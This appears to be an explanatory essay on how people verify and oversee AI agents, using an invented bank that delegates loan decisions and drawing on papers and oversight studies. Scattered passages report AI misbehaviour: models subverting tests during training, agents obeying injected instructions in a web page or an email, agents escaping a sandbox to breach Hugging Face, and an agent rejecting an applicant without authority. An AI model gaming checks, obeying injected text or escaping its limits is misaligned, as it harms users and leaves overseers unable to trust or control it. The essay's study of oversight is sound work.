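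Drexler thinks AI fits the same pattern. Several models would propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People would choose a plan with advice from other models, and specialised systems with limited authority and resources would carry out parts of it. He expects this structure to produce trustworthy results even when individual components are unreliable, because the critics and monitors have roles that set them against the systems they check. He also thinks a system that has to finish one task on time and within budget has no reason to gather resources without limit, though a system with an open-ended goal might.

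The comparison with spacecraft is imperfect because each valve in a rocket has an engineer who understands it and has tested it, even though nobody understands the whole rocket. A 100,000-line program written by agents may have no such person for any part of it. This arrangement can still work, but only if the tests between the parts are good enough to replace the engineer. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists how a world that works this way could fail among the questions he leaves underexplored.

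### When doing the work costs less than checking it

Whether tests can replace the engineer depends partly on what the tests cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around this cost. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that people can use an agent safely without understanding how it works, provided they can verify what it produced. For example, people can use AI to predict how a protein folds because they can check the answer without retracing how the AI reached it. Their contrasting example is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

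The model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In its simplest form, task i has two costs:

c_A(i) = i / K

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

The cost of automating a task, c_A, falls as computing power K grows. The cost of human verification, c_H, depends on the wage w, the verifier's experience S, and t(i), the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. A compiler reports errors in code within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail. Companies automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it when c_H is below B, the most that verification is worth to them. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

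| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power (K) lets agents do more tasks, but it doesn't make more tasks affordable to verify. Suppose that the wage is 1 and that people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly over the range. When K is 0.3, agents do 30% of tasks and nobody verifies half of those, or 15% of all tasks. When K doubles, agents do 60% and nobody verifies 30%. When K reaches 1, agents do every task and nobody verifies half of them. Unverified work has more than tripled, even though verification has become no harder.

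In this example, the unverified share of the agents' work stays at half. Catalini and colleagues expect that share to rise, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge work, so S falls and verification costs more. They don't count on AI auditors to verify the rest, since an auditor that resembles the agent may share its blind spots.

A company may have good reason to use agents in the runaway risk zone, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a check would cost the bank $8 per application and prevent $20 of harm on average. If the bank bears only a fifth of that harm, the check saves it only $4, so it skips the check, even though checking would leave the bank and everyone else $12 better off in total.

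Catalini and colleagues want to change that calculation by making companies that deploy agents pay for the harm those agents cause, for instance with compulsory insurance above a certain level of autonomy. This raises B and moves tasks into the safe zone. Insurers can't set a price without knowing how often agents fail, so regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and auditable records. Governments would also fund registries of outcomes and collections of rare failures, which companies otherwise have little reason to share. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the risks of the most advanced systems.

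The model is theoretical and includes no estimate of how much work falls into each zone. Its formula also makes the cost of verification exactly proportional to the wait, so verifying a loan that takes two years to go bad costs 730 times as much as verifying one that goes bad in a day, even though nobody works during the wait. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the wait as a period in which someone is liable for an undetected error. That is a reason for the cost to rise with time, but not necessarily in proportion to it.

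Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, enjoyed the paper's ideas but had doubts about its theory sections. He wrote in *Import AI 447* that they had "the distinct texture of AI-generated content", though he admitted that he had no way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank four chatbots for help with the manuscript. The central observation holds up without the equations, because more computing power makes work cheaper but doesn't make a bad loan default any sooner.

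### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics is the clearest example of work that is hard to do but easy to check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so a mathematician who completely distrusts an AI system can still accept what it has proved.

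When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel has no bug and the proof relies on no extra assumptions. A reviewer can check for extra assumptions quickly, because Lean will list every assumption behind a theorem on request. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but it prints a warning.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that no customer's account can ever go below zero, and represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers are never negative, and Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. The proof therefore takes one line and would succeed whatever the rest of the program did. To catch this, a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is still far less work than reading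 a proof that may run to hundreds of pages.

OpenAI's largest release of mathematics so far contains both checked and unchecked work. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many of the results, but not all, came with Lean versions, which software can check. OpenAI said that some of the others could contain issues.

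Some did have errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone identified a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen more. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean version and 216 don't. OpenAI plans to add more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Until it does, specialists have to read the other arguments line by line, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that a major result typically takes months or years of expert review. A result that took three hours to produce and takes a year to verify belongs in Catalini and colleagues' runaway risk zone,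 and a Lean version moves it towards their safe zone.

A correct proof of the right statement can still disappoint its readers. In an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had written a Lean version of every argument. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect this problem, so checking for it requires someone who knows the literature.

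People may also accept a proof long before they understand it. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the October release. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group thinks people still need time to understand the results and fit them into existing knowledge. That understanding is much of the reason mathematicians do the work, though a bank can usually do without it if the answer is right.

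Drexler expects models to write software together with proofs that it works, which would extend this kind of checking to ordinary business. The bank could ask for a proof that its software obeys the following rule:

*For every application, if the status is "rejected" and the reason is "identity", then a member of staff has reviewed it.*

A proof would cover every possible application, whereas a clerk who reads 300 traces learns for certain about only those 300. But a programmer has to define "reviewed". If the software marks an application as reviewed whenever a clerk opens the file, it can satisfy the rule without giving the applicant a real review. The proof would also cover only the ordinary software around the model, so it would not show that the model had read the applicant's payslip correctly.

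### What results would tell the bank

Most of the bank's work has no equivalent of Lean. How much the bank can rely on checking results depends on how soon it learns each one.

| What the bank wants to know | How it finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent compare the income with the threshold correctly? | Ordinary code repeats the comparison | At once |
| Do the two surnames belong to one person? | The applicant sends her marriage certificate | Within days |
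| Will an accepted applicant repay? | She pays or she doesn't | After months or years |
| Would a rejected applicant have repaid? | Nobody lent her the money | Usually never |
| Do rejections fall unfairly on one group? | Staff compare rejection rates | After hundreds of cases |

Checking results works well for the comparison and the surnames. It also works for accepted loans, though slowly, because the bank loses money on its mistakes and has good reason to look for them. It doesn't work for wrongful rejections, because an applicant who never receives a loan can't prove the agent wrong by repaying it. An agent that turns away too many good customers therefore looks cautious. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, t is effectively infinite for such a case.

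Aggregate results can reveal unfairness to a group. Suppose the bank rejects 10% of applicants overall but 13% of the recently married, who make up 2% of applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, staff need about 840 applications from recently married people. If the bank receives 200 of these a day, it has enough after about four days. A bank that receives 100 applications a day in total would need well over a year.

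Both banks would also have to know which applicants had recently married, and their forms may not ask. The numbers don't show what causes the difference either. Recently married applicants might have lower incomes, or the agents might be failing them because of their surnames, and someone has to read the traces to find out. Checking results greatly reduces that reading by showing staff where to look.

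Even when results come back quickly, an agent can pass the check without doing the job. Catalini and colleagues cite research in which models being trained on programming tasks learned to subvert the tests instead of fixing their code. Researchers caught this only because a second model was monitoring the first one's chain of thought. Checking results also misses harm done along the way. For example, an agent may email an applicant's passport to a stranger and still reach the right decision on the application.

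### The argument against full autonomy

Some harms can't happen if the agent lacks the means to cause them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that certain abilities should be kept from all agents. They worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. They sort systems into five levels by how much a person leaves to the model.

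| Level | What the model decides | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It summarises an application for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sends the file to the lending team or the identity team |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what values | It queries the address register with a surname and a postcode |
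| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It handles the whole application, as the bank's agents do now |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to reach a register for which it has no tool |

They object to the top level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a route the developers never considered, and so get around any limits they set.

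Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports. They grouped the claims under 14 values and asked how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy rises. They concluded that risk grows with autonomy for safety, security and privacy, while benefits and risks can both grow for assistance, efficiency and relevance. They saw "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommended semi-autonomous systems that people keep some control over.

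They also cite a nuclear false alarm. By their account, computers wrongly indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This supports keeping a person in charge of grave decisions, but also checking results, since those people had a second, independent source to check against.

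The analysis ranks risks by reasoning, without measuring them, and doesn't fully explain why the benefits that grow up to the fourth level should stop growing there. The line Mitchell and colleagues drew in 2025 now matters in everyday work, because coding agents write and run new code all day. Such an agent stays below the top level only while it keeps within its predefined constraints, and those constraints don't always hold. In July 2026, ETV Bharat reports, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and breached Hugging Face's systems. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

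### Permissions and deliberate friction

The bank's agents already have less than full autonomy, yet one of them rejected the married applicant without authority. Narrower permissions would have helped her, but a ban on full autonomy would not have.

Permissions work because the model only writes a tool call, while the bank's software carries it out. Before it does, the software can compare the call with a list of permitted calls and refuse anything else, whatever the model has written. Computer security has long had a rule for drawing up such lists, known as least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job requires. The bank's agents could originally read forms, query the register, enter any decision and send letters. A narrower list might allow an agent to:

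- read only the application it is working on;
- enter "accepted", "referred" or "rejection proposed", but never "rejected";
- send only standard letters, and only to the address on the form;
- take at most 60 steps and five minutes.

Under this list, two surnames could at worst lead the agent to propose a rejection, which a clerk would see before any letter went out. The agent could not email the passport to a stranger, because it would have no email tool.

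Deliberate friction, such as an approval point or a cap on the rate of some action, slows agents down where a fast mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a bank's agents handle 1,000 applications an hour and normally reject 100 of them. One morning an engineer introduces a faulty instruction that makes the agents reject everyone. If the software halts them after 150 rejections in an hour, they stop after nine minutes. Without the cap, they could reject all 10,000 applicants by evening. But a fault that adds five wrongful rejections an hour would stay under the cap indefinitely.

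#### Failures that nobody foresaw

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that limits matter, but object that relying on limits alone assumes someone can predict how an agent will fail. They want monitoring for the failures that nobody predicted, and point out that agents already fail in both predictable and unpredictable ways. In their more predictable example, text hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to go to a user's banking site and extract the login details. In the less predictable one, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, let an attacker email it instructions to send out a user's sensitive files.

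Their objection is strongest against lists of forbidden actions, because someone has to think of each one. A list of permitted actions requires less foresight. If Comet could have opened only the sites its task required, the hidden text would have failed even if no engineer had imagined it. The bank only has to know which actions are involved in handling an application, and the list excludes all others.

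Neither kind of list helps when an agent does harm through actions its job requires. An office assistant has to read emails and open files, so the Copilot attack used abilities that Copilot's makers could hardly have removed. At the bank, an agent may mistake a weekly wage for a monthly one and propose a rejection, which it is allowed to do. It might also type a passport number into the postcode field of a query, which would send the number to the company that runs the address register. The bank can have its software refuse anything in that field that doesn't look like a postcode, but somebody has to think of adding that check first.

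#### What limits cost

Every limit on delegation also leaves people with work that agents could have done. If a clerk needed 15 minutes to handle an application by hand, the bank would need about 310 clerks for its 10,000 daily applications. If agents only extracted the text and did the arithmetic, and a clerk spent four minutes on each decision, it would need about 83. It needed 31 when clerks reviewed only doubts about identity and proposed rejections. A bank that refused to delegate anything it couldn't follow might employ ten times as many people on this work as its competitors, and its applicants would probably wait longer for an answer.

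Those applicants would not necessarily get fairer decisions from clerks either. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list consistency as a possible advantage of agents, because mood, hunger and tiredness affect clerks but not software. They add that language models have their own inconsistencies.

Catalini and colleagues think that governments would be wasting their time if they tried to slow automation, given how strongly firms and countries compete. Yet their own model leads to a limit on how much a company should delegate:

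L ≤ X / ((1 − τ)(1 − s))

L is the amount of work agents do, X is the amount of undetected bad work the company will tolerate, and s is the share of agents' work that people can reliably verify. The symbol τ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches what people intended, so 1 − τ can roughly represent the share of unverified decisions that go wrong.

Suppose the bank tolerates ten undetected bad decisions a day and 1% of unverified decisions go wrong. If it can verify half of all decisions, it may delegate 10 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 2,000 a day. If it can verify 90% of them, the limit rises to 10,000, which is the bank's entire workload. Better checks therefore allow more delegation, and a bank that can verify only half of its decisions should keep four-fifths of its applications with clerks. To use the formula, the bank has to estimate the 1%, which it can do only by having people check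 a sample of decisions for errors.

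## Whether people can judge work they did not do

A bank can estimate how often its agents go wrong only if the people checking a sample of decisions can recognise the bad ones. Having a person approve a rejection before the letter is sent depends on the same ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Researchers have begun to test how well people can do this by giving them flawed advice, hiding known errors in finished work, and studying people who oversee agents in their jobs.

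### Bankers with a biased adviser

The largest of these experiments is also the most similar to the invented bank. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

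The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which a loan of 100 units grew to 300 and the borrower decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

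Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair model's recommendations, and a third saw a generic model's. The screen showed how much each characteristic had counted toward a recommendation. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models' discrimination. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences.

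Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals in their study followed the model's advice in 55% of cases. That is only slightly more often than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between the two applicants. They often disagreed with the model, but not in ways that corrected its bias.

They also had a reason to accept biased advice. Their pay depended on how well the applicant they chose had performed, and the generic lending model was correct about 92% of the time on the researchers' data, compared with 85% for the fair one. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The experiment therefore tested whether people would resist a recommendation as much as whether they could see what was wrong with it.

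HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were qualified and had equal credentials, but participants' choices still reflected the bias in the advice.

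### Errors hidden in an agent's work

Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is simpler than checking work that an agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

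One task was to add up a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks with a silent defect |
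|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The remaining two fixes happened in other ways. Nearly everyone tried to check, but many checked the wrong thing, for instance by asking the agent whether its code was correct. In five tasks, evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not realize what it meant.

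Participants rarely knew they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill made more difference than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The average success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

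People do much worse when they approve actions in passing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

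Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers caught six. Adding a tester's review after the check would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment, with none of their own files at risk. They also saw one command at a time in the middle of another job, whereas a clerk at the bank would spend ten minutes on a case. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about careful review than about permission requests.

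In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did better, but still caught only 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off the right rating, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

False alarms matter because most cases are sound. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 proposed rejections are wrong and its clerks perform as these experts did. They would catch 22 wrongful rejections, miss 28, and object to 95 sound ones. If the bank reversed every rejection that a clerk objected to, it would end up with 123 wrong decisions instead of 50. Clerks can avoid this by treating an objection as a reason to get more evidence, such as a marriage certificate, before changing the decision.

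### How developers oversee agents

Experiments measure how many errors people catch but show little about how they review their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Most of the developers used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, or relied on the default settings. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves and let the agent write the rest.

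Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made this seem unnecessary, because the agent soon finished and the developer could look at the result. When developers did check during a run, they skimmed the log or noticed that the agent was taking unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work, and had to stop it and start again.

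How closely developers read the finished code depended on what it was for. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask him exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case the fix had changed something else.

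They coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, so a sensible plan made the result seem sound. Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that left people open to the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. One participant in that experiment said they assumed the solution was right once the checks had passed.

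The people interviewed were heavy users at well-resourced companies, describing their own habits. Interviews can show that people take shortcuts, but not how often those shortcuts let a bad change through. Agents have also changed a lot since the summer of 2025, and a developer who now leaves one running for hours is no longer assigning the small tasks that made quick checks reasonable.

### Right answers from the wrong method

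The laboratory behind Passi and Singh's primer had particular reason to look beyond results, since its biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks by methods a scientist would accept.

In one task, an agent analysed videos of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin of error. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, but with a different fly the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

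Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could quickly check the analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right legs and seeing whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But he also described an error that such a plot can miss. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language common in science, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without an error message and the plot still looks plausible.

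The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions left less room for shortcuts, but the scientists might then be testing their own plan more than the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones used more tokens and so cost more.

These examples come from specialists whose job was to find such faults and who had a reference answer to compare the work with. They show that finished work can hide a bad method, but not how often it does. A bank clerk reviewing an agent's decision would have less information. If the agent approved an applicant after checking only one of her three payslips, the decision might well be right, and the clerk couldn't tell from it that the agent had skipped the other two.

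People who know a subject deeply can contribute something that agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors, and other agents caught many of the rest. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The figures are based on who caught each error, so they probably leave out errors that nobody noticed.

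*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which people failed to correct an agent's mistake. In 38 of the 152 incidents, the agent kept working from a mistaken understanding of the situation and carried the error into later steps without the user seeing it. In others, the agent acted too fast for anyone to react, or took a consequential action without pausing for approval. Because these incidents are all failures, they do not show how often people succeed in correcting agents, but they do show that reviewers have no chance to stop some errors.

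### What people approve and interrupt

Records of product use can cover many more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

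That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone has spotted an error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

Businesses and developers who use Claude through its API supervised it less on harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether someone later reviewed the work in a customer's own system.

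By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. Telling careful review from habit requires planting a dangerous command and checking whether users reject it. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, perhaps because they paid more attention to plans or because they had more opinions about them.

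Anthropic found that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This doesn't prove that the automatic check was safer, because users mostly chose the mode themselves, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action.

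On 14 August, the automatic check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they expect the problem to get worse the longer people use agents. Mitchell and Ghosh earlier argued against fully autonomous agents. Passi co-wrote both the developer interviews and the laboratory primer, so the three works are not independent.

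Their argument starts with product design. Users have to supervise an agent while trying to get a job done. The agent shows a stream of plans, tool calls and reasoning in the form that suits the software, and repeatedly asks for approval. People come to decide quickly and out of habit, and they find it hard to switch to slow, careful thought when an unusual request appears.

People who no longer do the work gradually get out of practice and know less about the current case, so they are poorly prepared to take over when they most need to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

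Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train a model, tired reviewers will reward plans that are short, confident and easy to approve. The next model then produces more of these, and people scrutinise them even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has.

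The evidence above supports the first step fairly well, at least for permission requests. The claim that skills decay needs evidence of change over time, but most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite does not measure such change.

| Evidence they cite | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Bainbridge's article of 1983 | A reason to expect people to lose skill, from long before AI agents existed |
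| Studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and "intuition rust" | The claim itself, though the paper gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for them |
| Brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | Weaker connectivity between brain regions during use, not lasting loss of ability |
| Users' accounts of dull supervision and wandering attention | That people notice a problem, not that they have become less able |
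| Studies in which people trusted fluent answers or answers with citations | Poor judgment of AI output, which could be just as poor on the first day |
| The interviews with 17 developers | Reliance on shortcuts, with no measurement of skill before or after |

To show that supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would need to test people without AI before and after months of supervision, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study of people who oversee agents in their account of the evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents made no detectable difference to how well people found defects, which gives some reason to doubt that supervision erodes skill. But their study included only 36 people, too few to rule out an effect, and it compared different people at one time.

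Fatigue is better documented than lost skill, and is easy to mistake for it. The testers who caught 5% of dangerous commands late in a session still knew what a dangerous command looks like, and might well have caught more after a break. A clerk who has not assessed a payslip herself for two years may need retraining instead. If using agents does reduce people's skill, many are already exposed, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

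One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than research on human attention can follow. Still, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed some signs of adapting. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they were better at interpreting what they found.

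### Remedies, tested and untested

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some for developers to build into agents and others for the organisations that deploy them. They report no trials of their own, and the evidence for individual remedies varies a lot.

Better interfaces could show reviewers what a passing check has established and which requirements nobody has tested. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people find errors in the work of agents that operate a computer, and cites research in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. But explanations alone may not help much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see that gender had influenced the generic models' recommendations, yet the discrimination continued. Since everyone who received advice also received an explanation, the study cannot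 show whether they would have done worse without one.

*Deciding first* means that a reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because seeing the AI's view first can anchor a person's judgment. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their ratings after seeing the AI's output. This protected them from the planted errors, but they also gained little from correct advice. At the bank, a clerk who had to decide each case before seeing the agent's proposal would repeat much of the agent's work.

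*Breaks and rotation* are a natural response to the fall from 17% to 5% during a session. The fall suggests shorter sessions would help, but Anthropic did not test this by assigning some people to take breaks. Rotation can also mean regularly doing the job without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues propose as a remedy for lost skill. Testing that remedy would take months.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for *protected time*, which Passi and Singh recommend. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped those who failed. Participants who found the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, so a manager could not have recognised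 the careful reviewers by how busy they looked.

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, which is consistent with asking people for fewer but weightier reviews. To cut the number of reviews safely, the software has to pick the right cases for people to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compared agents by accuracy alone would miss this difference in how many reviewers they need.

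An organisation can use the method of these experiments as a routine check by adding *planted test errors*, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, to the work a reviewer checks. If the reviewer misses one, the organisation can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Participants improved between Dissanayake and colleagues' two rounds, which suggests that feedback helps, but they all got feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

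The benefit may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people faced the second situation, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a bank that planted an error once a month would learn how alert its clerks are, but would not make them more alert for long.

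Some of these remedies also have drawbacks for the people they are meant to help. Records of how long each clerk takes and how often she disagrees with the agent are a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use them to judge her performance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

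### Measuring reviewers in an ordinary office

None of these studies tested office clerks reviewing an agent's complete case file. An experiment can give a detection rate because the researchers know where the errors are, but errors are usually far more common in experiments than in an office. A third of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks had a silent defect, while a clerk at a well-run bank might see one bad case in a hundred and have many more chances to become less vigilant. Interviews and fieldwork explain how competent people come to accept bad work, but the people studied here were mostly programmers and scientists. Usage records cover millions of interactions, but they show only that someone clicked "approve" and can't establish whether the approval was correct.

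An office can get a more relevant figure by testing its own reviewers. The bank's 31 reviewers handle 1,500 cases a day, or about 48 each. If the bank gives each of them one planted case a day, the extra work comes to about five hours in total. The number of planted cases it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of errors that reviewers catch and d is the margin of error the bank will accept, at 95% confidence. With p at 0.5, the value that requires the most cases, and a margin of ten percentage points, n is about 96. The team as a whole would reach that in just over three working days. A single clerk would need 96 days, so the bank could learn quickly how well its review works but would have to wait months before judging any one person.

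The software would have to withdraw each planted case before it affected a real applicant. The bank would also have to vary the errors, because clerks who learned that every planted case involved two surnames would look for surnames. The bank can easily plant a mismatch it already knows about, but someone would have to know the work well to think of an error like the fly that stood in for the whole group.

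## Whether the records and their AI auditors can be believed

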